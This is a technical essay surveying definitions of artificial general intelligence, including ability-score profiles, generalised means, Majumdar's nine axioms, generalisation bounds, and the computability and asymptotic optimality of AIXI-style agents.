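*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The doubt seems reasonable. Patients care about a doctor's skill, and a doctor is no less skilled for having needed forty years of practice. Learning efficiency matters more to someone who wants to know how the doctor would cope with an entirely new disease. Chollet's measure suits that question, and he accepts that it is relative to a scope of tasks. For general AI, he recommends a comparison with humans in which both start from similar prior knowledge.

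### An educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues also take humans as their standard, but they measure present ability. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which test results tend to correlate.

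*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how they arrived at ten abilities. One standard list in the theory has sixteen, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones before defining their ten from the rest. Each ability is worth 10 points. In October 2025 they published these scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

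| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the scores do not cover recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra.

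The total score depends on how one divides the mind into abilities, even though each ability gets equal weight. The list of sixteen has a single ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, so long-term memory counts for 20 points. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally raises GPT-5's total from 57 to 61, but GPT-4's only from 27 to 28. The parts within each ability also have unequal weights. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points and planning is worth 1.

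The human standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 means mastery of everything on the list, not just a college education. Calculus is worth 2 points, so a historian who has forgotten all of it could score at most 98.

These definitions specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and they let people grade a system with the best tests available. A company therefore can't raise its score just by training a model on the published questions, but two careful graders may arrive at different totals. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already noted that anyone who moves from evaluating specific tasks to broad abilities no longer has a clear definition of the tasks.

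Psychologists have their own definition of general intelligence, which the debate about AI has largely ignored, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out. Their "g factor" is a single factor that accounts for much of the variation in people's results across different tests. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that the strength of this factor is a property of a population. It can be strong in a group that includes a few extreme specialists, so it does not measure how general any one person or machine is.

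### Combining the scores

Even after the abilities, tests and weights are settled, somebody has to decide how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Suppose one agent scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three abilities, and another scores 0.5 on all three. The first agent's arithmetic mean is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63, and its geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is 0.43. The second agent's mean is 0.5 either way, so it ranks lower than the first by the arithmetic mean but higher by the geometric mean.

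Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places such rules in one family. For n scores, the generalised mean is

((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is 0.25 in the example. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score, 0.1. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, so a system has to do well under both strict and lenient rules.

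He applied this to the profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5, using a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of the 57 in the table above. GPT-5's score fell to 24 and GPT-4's to 7. For the geometric mean alone, he reports 16 for GPT-5, but the true value is 0, because GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on how small that number is. With ten abilities and one zero, making the number a thousand times smaller halves the geometric mean. His 16 corresponds to one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 100 in his main formula, one millionth would give about 10.

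The score of 24 is less sensitive to this substitution and would drop only to about 22 with a true zero. It depends much more on the range of p. With a true zero, the geometric mean (p = 0) and every mean with a lower p are 0, so half of Fourati's range contributes nothing. If he had averaged over p from 0 to 1 instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 44.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent. GPT-4's score of 7 is also close to its 6 percent on another hard benchmark. These matches are weak evidence, because a benchmark's designers choose its difficulty, and an easier benchmark could have matched 58.

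His better argument is that abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one can hold back the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues agree up to a point. They compare the mind to an engine, warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. Fourati also cites the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. But that correlation doesn't show that one ability is useless without another, and AI systems often compensate for weak abilities. A model that can't store memories can keep a long document in its working memory, and one that recalls facts poorly can search for them.

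Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that using working memory in place of storage fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The same workaround may be adequate for a task that takes an hour. How much a strength should compensate for a weakness therefore depends partly on the task, so no single value of p will be right for all tasks.

### Relative or incoherent?

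| Definition | What the definer has to choose | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | Distributions over environments and goals; the cost of resources; the division into contexts | Expected success, success relative to resources, and a degree of generality |
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | A scale of difficulty and the problems at each level | Capability and generality |
| Chollet | A scope of tasks and a common unit for knowledge and experience | Efficiency of learning |
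| Hendrycks and colleagues | The human standard, abilities, tests, weights and rule of combination | A profile of ten scores and a total |

These choices make the definitions relative, but not incoherent. A definition would be incoherent if its conditions contradicted one another whatever we chose, and none of these is. Two of them have other problems. Chollet's measure can have a definite value that nobody can calculate, and the total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition remains somewhat vague until graders agree on the tests.

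Some conclusions also hold under many choices of weights and mean. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities, so it ranks at least as high under any weights and any value of p in Fourati's means.

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100, and no ability can earn more than its full marks. As long as every ability has some weight, a system scores 100 exactly when it earns full marks on all of them, whichever mean is used to combine the marks. The weights and the choice of mean therefore affect how close GPT-5 appears to be to AGI, but not whether a system qualifies, which depends on the list of abilities, the tests and the human standard.

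## A definition by nine axioms

Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks on each of ten named abilities. Majumdar also defines AGI by a list of conditions that an agent must meet all at once, but his conditions name no abilities, so they can apply to any set of tasks. He writes the definition as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

which means that agent A is an AGI relative to the task family T, the task distribution μ, the scoring function Π and the budget B. Logicians call such an expression a predicate, because it becomes true or false once someone fills in the letters. He calls the conditions axioms, although they are requirements on an agent rather than truths to reason from.

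The first five axioms are the core of the definition. The other four cover properties that people often include in the term AGI, and Majumdar requires all nine. In the table, s(A) is the agent's score on a random task from μ, P is a probability, and E is an average over such tasks. θ is a pass mark or a required gain, and δ is a permitted probability of failure. Their values can differ between axioms, except that autonomy uses the same θ and δ as breadth, and tool use has the same required gain as transfer.

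| Axiom | Condition | A cook it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The agent passes all but a small share of tasks: P(s(A) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ | One who copes with lunches but not with dinners or weddings |
| Adaptivity | It does so after some affordable number N of updates within the task: P(s(A after N updates) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ | One who is still lost after an hour in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Transfer | Practice on other tasks from μ raises its average: E s(A with practice) ≥ E s(A without practice) + θ, with θ > 0 | One who is no better after a year of services than before the first |
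| Compositionality | If it passes τ₁ and τ₂, it passes their combination τ₁ ⊕ τ₂ on a moderately larger budget, with probability at least 1 − δ | One who can make the soup and the roast but not both in one evening |
| Robustness | For every permitted change Δ to the tasks, its score falls by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ: P(Π(Δ(τ), A; B) ≥ Π(τ, A; B) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ | One who fails when somebody rearranges the cupboards |
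| Autonomy | It passes the tasks τ_g that result from high-level goals g: P(Π(τ_g, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ | One who needs a new recipe card for every request |
| Tool use | Tools raise its average: E s(A with tools) ≥ E s(A) + θ | One who does no better with a thermometer than without |
| Calibration | For every range I of stated confidence c, P(success given c in I) is within ε of E(c given c in I) | One who promises every dish on time and delivers half of them |
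| Constraint adherence | It rarely breaks a rule, P(violation) ≤ δ_C, and usually succeeds without doing so: P(s(A) ≥ θ and no violation) ≥ 1 − δ − δ_C | One who is punctual only by ignoring the hygiene rules |

The verdict depends on more than the four letters after the bar. Two people who agree on the tasks, their weights, the scoring and the budget can still disagree about whether A is an AGI if they set different pass thresholds. Majumdar's longer notation includes the thresholds and the permitted changes, but he usually leaves them out for readability. Even the longer notation omits the goals, tools and rules, which the verdict also depends on.

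### Where the axioms are too weak or too strong

Several axioms exclude less than their names suggest. An agent that is competent from the start meets the adaptivity axiom without adapting, because the formula uses its score after the updates, not the change in score. Compositionality applies only to pairs of tasks that the agent passes separately, so an agent that scores 0 on everything meets it automatically. That agent also meets the robustness axiom, because its score cannot fall. The breadth axiom does exclude it. But the definer sets a separate pass mark for compositionality, and that axiom cannot exclude any agent whose best score is below the mark.

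Majumdar's wording of the autonomy axiom requires only that there is some class of goals, and some way of turning each goal into a task, for which the agent succeeds often enough. A class with a single goal is enough if that goal translates into a task the agent already passes. The axiom constrains the agent only if somebody fixes the goals in advance.

The second half of constraint adherence follows from the first half combined with breadth. Suppose an agent fails at most 10 percent of its tasks and breaks a rule on at most 5 percent. Then at most 15 percent of tasks can involve a failure or a violation, so the agent must succeed within the rules on at least 85 percent, which is all the second half requires. Majumdar includes the second half so that an agent can't owe its performance to breaking rules. But with these numbers, every violation could still occur on a task that the agent passes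 only by cheating.

The transfer and tool-use axioms have the opposite fault, because an agent can stop qualifying as an AGI by getting better at its tasks. Both axioms require a gain of a fixed size, but no score can exceed 1. If the required gain is 0.1, an agent that averages 0.95 without tools fails the tool-use axiom, because tools can add at most 0.05. An agent that scores 1 on every task without tools fails it whenever the required gain is positive.

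An agent whose designers built in all its skill likewise fails the transfer axiom, because it cannot improve with practice. Majumdar may want that exclusion, which resembles Chollet's view that intelligence lies in learning rather than skill. His reason for excluding an agent that performs too well without a calculator is less clear. He could avoid excluding it by requiring tools to close a fixed share of the gap to a perfect score. At a share of 10 percent, the agent scoring 0.95 would have to reach 0.955 with tools, and a perfect agent would not have to improve at all.

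In an appendix, Majumdar gives a second version of adaptivity, under which, on almost every task, updates must not lower the agent's expected score. Neither version implies the other, though he calls the new one strictly weaker. An agent whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 during a task meets the original axiom with a pass mark of 0.7 but fails the new one, while an agent that stays at 0 fails the original and meets the new one.

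### Whether one agent can satisfy all nine

Majumdar's Theorem 6.1 states that some agent is an AGI under one task distribution but not under another. A proof of this theorem would also show that the definition is consistent, because no agent could satisfy contradictory axioms under any distribution.

His proof starts with an agent that scores higher on one task than on another. The first distribution puts all its weight on the task with the higher score, and the second puts all its weight on the other task. He then says that thresholds between the two scores make the axioms hold under the first distribution and fail under the second.

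The second half works because the agent fails breadth, and failing one axiom is enough. The first half requires the agent to meet all nine axioms, and a choice of thresholds can't guarantee that. Suppose the agent scores 0.8 on the good task with or without practice, and with or without tools. Its gain is then zero, which is too little to pass transfer or tool use, however low the definer sets the thresholds. Calibration also depends on the confidence the agent reports, and autonomy depends on a separate distribution over goals, which does not change when Majumdar moves the weight in μ.

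The theorem needs only one example, so a complete example repairs the proof. The example has ten equally likely tasks. Before practice, the agent scores 0.5 on every task. After practice, it scores 0.8 on nine tasks and 0.2 on the tenth, so its average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A tool adds 0.1 to its practised score on each task. The pass mark is 0.7 wherever an axiom requires one, the permitted probability of failure is 0.1, and the required gain is 0.1.

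| Axiom | Remaining details of the example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | None | The agent passes nine tasks in ten, and 0.9 ≥ 0.9 |
| Adaptivity | Interaction within a task leaves the score as it is | 0.9 ≥ 0.9 again |
| Transfer | None | 0.74 with practice against 0.50 without, a gain of 0.24 |
| Compositionality | Combining two tasks gives the harder of the two, on the same budget | Of 100 ordered pairs, 81 combine two good tasks into a good task; the other 19 include the tenth task, so the condition does not apply |
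| Robustness | The permitted changes swap the nine good tasks among themselves | No score changes |
| Autonomy | There are ten equally likely goals, one for each task | 0.9 ≥ 0.9 |
| Tool use | None | 0.84 with the tool against 0.74 without, a gain of exactly 0.10 |
| Calibration | The agent's confidence is 1 on the nine good tasks and 0 on the tenth | It always succeeds at confidence 1 and never at confidence 0; over all ten tasks, its success rate and average confidence are both 0.9 |
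| Constraint adherence | The agent never breaks a rule | The probability of a violation is 0, and 0.9 ≥ 0.9 − δ_C |

All nine axioms hold. If we move all the weight to the tenth task, breadth fails, which completes the proof of Theorem 6.1. If both distributions are admissible, the example also meets the extra condition needed for Proposition 5.1, which concerns tests that ignore the task distribution.

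### How little the agent needs to be

The definition is therefore consistent, but the tasks in the example could be ten sums, and the agent could simply look up each answer by task number in a list of ten. The tool could be a spell-checker that slightly improves each answer. Majumdar describes breadth as competence on a heterogeneous family of tasks, but the formula doesn't measure how different the tasks are.

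Majumdar intends the transfer axiom to exclude a "bag of independent skills", his term for an agent that learns each task separately. It doesn't do so in a small family of tasks. Suppose that practising a task fills in only that task's entry in the list. After six random practice tasks, the chance that a new random task is one of those already practised is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. Completing the list would raise its average by 0.24 from the level before practice, so the expected gain after six tasks is 0.24 × 0.47, or about 0.11. That is more than the required 0.1, although practising one task never helped the agent with another. Repeats are possible because Majumdar's "fresh" tasks come from the same distribution as the practice tasks. If the agent were scored only on tasks it had not practised, its gain would be zero.

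A larger family of tasks would also rule out the list, if the budget limits memory. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to multiply, too many for a list with an entry for each. But a pocket calculator with a large enough display can multiply any such pair by a short procedure, and nobody thinks pocket calculators are generally intelligent. To exclude the calculator, the definition has to include other kinds of tasks.

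The axioms don't specify which kinds of tasks to include. In another appendix, Majumdar gives example task families, such as following written instructions, solving problems with search or code, and making sequences of decisions in a changing environment. Success across families like these would be much closer to what people mean by general intelligence. But he offers them only as illustrations, so a ten-sum family is just as legitimate under his definition. The meaning of "AGI" in his sense therefore depends almost entirely on the tasks, their weights and the budget.

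*An Axiomatic Approach to General Intelligence* (Kwon and Paeng, 2026) instead places conditions on how an agent works inside, using ten axioms for a framework called SANC(E₃). An intelligent system must have a limited capacity for active representations. Similar representations compete, and the system strengthens those it selects and gradually forgets the others. It must also tend to reduce an "energy" E₃, a weighted sum of its errors in reconstructing experience, the complexity of its stock of representations, and the cost of changing them. The ten-entry list would fail because it forms no representations of its own. But no axiom refers to success at a task, so a system could satisfy all ten and be useless, and two systems that behave identically could receive different verdicts. Kwon and Paeng propose the axioms as necessary conditions and consider human intelligence the only known system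 that fully satisfies them. They base this claim on using human intelligence as their model, not on measurements of people. They also leave several rules, such as how fast confidence in a representation grows or fades, to whoever builds the system.

### Practice scores and true scores

The transfer axiom requires practice to help, and Majumdar's Theorem 6.3 is supposed to limit how far it can. He draws n practice tasks independently from μ and lets a learning rule turn them into an adapted agent. The agent's practice score is its average on those n tasks, and its true score is its average over the whole distribution. The theorem bounds the expected difference:

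|E[true score − practice score]| ≤ √(2I/n).

Here I is the mutual information between the practice tasks and the adapted agent, a measure of how much examining the agent would reveal about the tasks. If the agent would have turned out the same whatever it practised, I is 0. Learning the result of one fair coin toss gives one bit of information, or about 0.69 in the formula's units.

Majumdar takes the bound from *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017). For scores between 0 and 1, their result gives √(I/(2n)), which is half as large as Majumdar's figure, so his theorem is correct but looser than it needs to be. *The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) restates the result with the tighter constant.

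Suppose a company has eight finished agents and keeps the one that does best on 100 practice tasks. This choice can carry at most three bits of information about the tasks, or 2.08 nats, the unit the formula uses. On average, the chosen agent's practice score differs from its true score by at most √(2.08/200), or about 0.10. If the company had picked the agent before looking at the tasks, I would be 0 and the practice score would be right on average.

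So the less an agent has absorbed from its practice tasks, the better its practice score predicts its true score. Majumdar concludes the opposite in Corollary 6.3. He writes that if I is small, for example because the learning rule has few resources, then gains on the practice tasks cannot reliably certify large gains across the distribution. But a small I makes the right-hand side of the inequality small, which keeps the two scores close.

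An agent that absorbs a lot of information from its practice questions risks doing much worse on new ones. Suppose an agent memorises the answers to n yes-or-no questions, where the answers are as random as coin tosses. It gets every practice question right and half of all new questions, a difference of 0.5. It also stores at least one bit (0.69 nats) per question, so I is at least 0.69n and the bound is at least √(0.69/2), or 0.59, which is consistent with that difference. Xu and Raginsky also conclude that a learning algorithm overfits less when it extracts less information from its data.

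There may be a sound idea behind the corollary. A learner that can absorb very little may also improve very little. Its true score and practice score will then both be low, so the practice score won't be misleading. Xu and Raginsky describe a trade-off between fitting the practice data and keeping the two scores close. Bouyahia and colleagues study one version of this trade-off in data augmentation, which means training a system on altered copies of its examples, such as slightly rotated pictures. With stronger alterations, the trained system retains less information about individual examples, but the training data also becomes less like the real data.

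Even when I is small, the bound applies only to the average error over many repetitions of the whole process, in which overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Xu and Raginsky have another bound for the size of the error regardless of its direction, which gives about 0.12 instead of 0.10 for the choice among eight agents.

For modern systems, the information term I may be too large for the bound to be useful. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each could hold up to 16 billion bits. If all of those bits were information about its practice tasks, the bound would stay above 1, and so exclude nothing, until there were more than five billion tasks. Bouyahia and colleagues note that in theory I can be infinite when the learning rule is deterministic and the parameters can take any real value. They describe a refinement that measures the information about each example separately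 and gives a tighter bound.

None of this limits the size of transfer. Theorem 6.3 compares one agent's scores on old and new tasks, whereas the transfer axiom compares an agent that has practised with one that has not. The theorem's old and new tasks also come from the same distribution, so it does not apply to transfer to another task family. Majumdar's abstract nevertheless claims that his results rule out unbounded generalisation across families. Scores run from 0 to 1, so no gain can exceed 1 anyway. In an appendix, he suggests replacing the transfer axiom with the condition that gains stay below some finite constant, but every agent, including one that learns nothing, meets that condition with a constant of 1.

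### Practice on independent tasks

Lemma 12.2, in a later appendix, does compare the right two agents. Majumdar claims there that, for a new task τ and data D from the practice tasks,

|E Π(τ, A with practice; B) − E Π(τ, A without practice; B)| ≤ √(2I(τ; D)).

The information term on the right is now I(τ; D), the information between the new task and the practice data. If we draw all the tasks independently, as the transfer axiom specifies, the practice tasks carry no information about which task comes next. I(τ; D) is therefore 0, and the lemma implies that practice does not change the expected score.

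This is false. Suppose a family has only one task, and practice raises the agent's score on it from 0.5 to 0.8. The next task is certain to be that one, so the practice data can't give any information about which task it is. I(τ; D) is therefore 0, but the gain is 0.3. The agent that fills in its list of ten answers one entry at a time is another counterexample, with a gain of 0.11 from six independent practice tasks.

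If the lemma were true, no agent could satisfy the transfer axiom, which requires a positive gain from independent tasks. No agent would then be an AGI under any distribution, and Theorem 6.1 would be false. The two results in Majumdar's paper therefore contradict each other, and the lemma is the one to drop.

Majumdar calls the lemma a direct consequence of standard bounds, without giving a full derivation. The closest result in Xu and Raginsky concerns one function of two quantities, such as the score of a practised agent on a task. It limits how much the average score changes if we replace a dependent agent and task with an independent pair. When the task is independent of the practice, the average doesn't change. But the agent in the independent pair has still practised, so the result doesn't provide the comparison with a beginner that the lemma requires.

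Knowledge of what tasks have in common carries over from one task to the next, and it can help a great deal even when each task is drawn independently. For example, someone who learns French by talking to random strangers in Paris can't predict who the next stranger will be, but the practice still helps because the strangers all speak French.

*Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) gives a framework for learning about such common features that also shows when practice is useless. The minimum excess risk is the lowest expected loss an agent can achieve from its data, minus the lowest it could achieve if it knew the underlying pattern. Suppose the right answer is either always yes or always no, with equal chances, and the agent doesn't know which. Without practice it is right half the time, and after one example it is always right, so the minimum excess risk falls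 from 0.5 to 0. Xu and Raginsky prove that more data never makes the best achievable loss worse. An agent that already does as well as full knowledge of the pattern would allow can therefore be expected to gain nothing from practice, and it would fail Majumdar's transfer axiom.

Researchers have also proved that practice can help in much richer families. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) considers a learner that uses many related tasks to narrow down the kinds of solution worth trying. Under certain restrictions, a set of candidate solutions that works well on enough practice tasks will also work well on new tasks from the same source.

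Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, show how the benefit can grow with the amount of practice. Their learner sees m examples from each of several domains, which are independent draws from one distribution. It looks for a way of describing the data that keeps the remaining problem simple even in the hardest domain it has seen. It then faces a new problem with n examples, and its error is at most of the order

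(n/ln n)^(−β + r),

where β is the best exponent that any description in the learner's repertoire can guarantee, and r shrinks towards 0 as m grows. Suppose β is 0.8 and a modest amount of practice gives an r of 0.2. With 1,000 examples of the new problem, the expression is about 0.051. With enough practice to make r negligible, it is about 0.019, although the number of examples of the new problem hasn't changed.

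The theorem depends on a single description working well for all the domains, and on the practice domains being reasonably representative of the rest. It also requires the set of possible descriptions to satisfy two technical limits on its size. Fukuchi and colleagues say that constructing concrete sets within these limits is an important open problem. They tested the practical idea separately by adding a complexity penalty to existing learning methods, which then consistently made better use of the examples in new tasks.

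## Whether a general agent can exist

If the task family contains only ten sums, a list of ten answers satisfies all of Majumdar's axioms, so a general agent trivially exists for a small enough family. Whether one exists is a hard question when the family contains all computable environments, and the answer depends on what it means for an agent to exist.

A perfect strategy for chess exists as a mathematical object, because the game is finite and some strategy must be at least as good as all the others. It also exists as a program, which could work backwards from every possible final position. But no computer is fast enough to finish that work, so nobody can find the strategy. Some mathematical objects don't even exist as programs, such as the table that records whether each program finishes, because that question is undecidable.

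### AIXI as a program

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, exists as a mathematical object. At least one policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) achieves the maximum score if rewards have an upper limit, later rewards count for less, and the agent has finitely many actions.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can compute AIXI's policy, whichever universal machine supplies the prior weights. If a program could, we could use it to build an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has done anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some prior probability, say 0.001. In this environment, AIXI receives only zeros, and the reward it expects from following its policy eventually falls below 0.001. But every zero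 is consistent with this environment, so AIXI still gives it a probability of at least 0.001, and therefore expects a reward of at least 0.001 from deviating. AIXI would then deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

The difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. If the agent knows the environment's program, another program can find a policy as close to the best as we like, even if the environment never ends, by looking far enough ahead that the remaining rewards barely affect the total.

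Leike and Hutter therefore try a weaker standard. A quantity is limit computable if a program can make a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. For example, a program can guess whether another program will finish by answering "no" while it runs and switching to "yes" if it stops. The guess is always right eventually, but a "no" may later change to "yes".

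AIXI in its original form fails even this standard on some universal machines. One obstacle is that no amount of calculation may show whether two actions are exactly equal in value, even if their estimated values agree to more and more decimal places. Another is that the original definition counts only futures in which the environment goes on forever. An agent maximising reward under this definition would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an eternity of no reward over a reward of 1 after which the environment ends.

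Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by counting rewards in all futures and accepting any policy within a small margin of the best. This version of AIXI is limit computable, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time. But on some universal machines, no program can compute this version, because it could be used to determine which programs halt.

We also can't simply switch on a limit-computable agent, because somebody has to stop the calculation at some point and act on the current guess. If a program decides when to stop, the whole system is itself a program, and somebody can build an adversarial environment for it.

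### Learning to do well everywhere

AIXI is best on average under its weights, but it may do badly in the environment it is actually in. Asymptotic optimality is a standard that doesn't need weights. At each step, it compares the reward the agent can expect from then on with the most any agent could expect from the same position. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually closes the gap between the two in every environment in the family. Versions of this standard differ in how the gap has to close.

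| Version | What must approach zero |
|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 |
| In mean | The expected gap |
| Weak | The average gap over all steps so far, with probability 1 |

An agent that makes the same mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps, so it can be weakly optimal. It is not optimal in the other two senses, because the gap reappears with each mistake. AIXI is not even weakly optimal. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it stops exploring too early in some environments.

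Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments if it discounts later rewards computably. In an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because it earns nothing during them. A second environment is identical except that, after that point, a long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it receives the same rewards as in the first environment and never gets more than 0.5.

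An agent can escape this argument by exploring at random. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the probability approaches zero, but the expected number of explorations keeps growing, to about 7 in the first thousand steps and 14 in the first million. This schedule can still miss an opportunity that arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the expected number of explorations at those steps is only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

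In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) make exploration depend on how much the agent expects to learn. Their agent, Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to follow those it expects to be more informative. Its initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn, so its probability of exploring falls to zero. Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided its planning horizon stays bounded.

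Thompson sampling is an older and simpler method. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that this agent is optimal in mean if the true environment is on its list. It isn't strongly optimal, because it can keep drawing environments with a hidden reward that the true environment lacks, and searching for it. They leave open whether it is weakly optimal, although some later papers describe it that way.

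None of these agents is a program when the family contains all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic program can be even weakly optimal in that family, because an environment can run a copy of the program to predict its action and give a reward of 1 only for a different action. They leave open whether a program that uses randomness could succeed, but think it unlikely.

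A small change to the spiteful environment seems enough to make a program that tosses coins fail all three versions. Suppose the program has two actions and always decides after finitely many tosses. The environment can then calculate the probability of each action and give a reward of 1 for whichever the program is less likely to choose, and 0 for the other. The program's expected reward is at most 0.5 per step, while another agent could get 1 every time, so the gap never falls below 0.5.

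However, limit computability is enough for weak optimality. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit-computable agent that achieves weak optimality by exploring in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough.

Lattimore and Hutter don't consider their result a disaster for artificial general intelligence, because the environment in which a program fails is about as complex as the program itself, and the world is not usually designed to make programs fail. They also point out that a program with a source of random numbers can be weakly optimal in smaller families of environments, such as the family of all deterministic environments with finitely many states and rational rewards. The impossibility applies to the family of all computable environments, and the right lesson seems to me to be that a definition of general intelligence doesn't have to use that family.

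### The price of trying everything

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with what is still possible from its present position. An agent in a pit that no agent could climb out of is therefore optimal.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that such agents also tend to end up in the pit. Suppose a strongly optimal agent keeps facing the same kind of situation and has tried a certain sequence of actions there only five times. Everything it has seen also fits an environment in which the sixth attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. That environment is computable, so the agent must do well in it too, and so must eventually make the sixth attempt. The same reasoning then applies to the seventh. The agent therefore tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every kind of situation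 that keeps recurring.

If one of those courses of action has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500. Under the theorem, the agent therefore ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets recurring chances to destroy itself. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents.

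The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't really offer near-maximal rewards forever. But Inq and Thompson sampling try everything even without that assumption.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never be sure that he couldn't. AIXI can be cautious in the same way. In another of their examples, one button always pays 0.5. A second button has a 50 percent chance of never paying. Otherwise, it pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that it will never pay has risen to 102/103. For an agent that values each reward at 90 percent of the one before, another attempt is now worth at most 0.455, so the agent sticks with 0.5. If the second button would have started paying at step 150, the agent never finds out. The agent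 is therefore not asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues think its behaviour is reasonable, and I agree.

An agent called Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. This guarantee is much weaker than optimality in every environment, and Mentee's safety depends on how careful the mentor is. But an agent with this guarantee seems far more worth building than one that has to try everything.

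### Agents that model other agents

All these proofs assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible. AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is not itself computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI isn't among them. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that two interacting AIXIs will ever learn to predict each other.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. The problem is to find a large set of strategies such that a player who considers every one of them possible has a best reply that is also in the set. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each believes the other will cooperate until a certain round, or until betrayed, and defect from then on. The best reply is to cooperate until the other's defection seems near and then defect first, which is a strategy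 of the same kind. But if each also thinks the other might play tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the whole set. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 above one half?" The program can also consult the oracle, including about itself.

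Such an oracle avoids paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly the one in the query. Without this randomness, a program could create a paradox by querying the oracle about its own output and then doing the opposite. If the oracle answers this program "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

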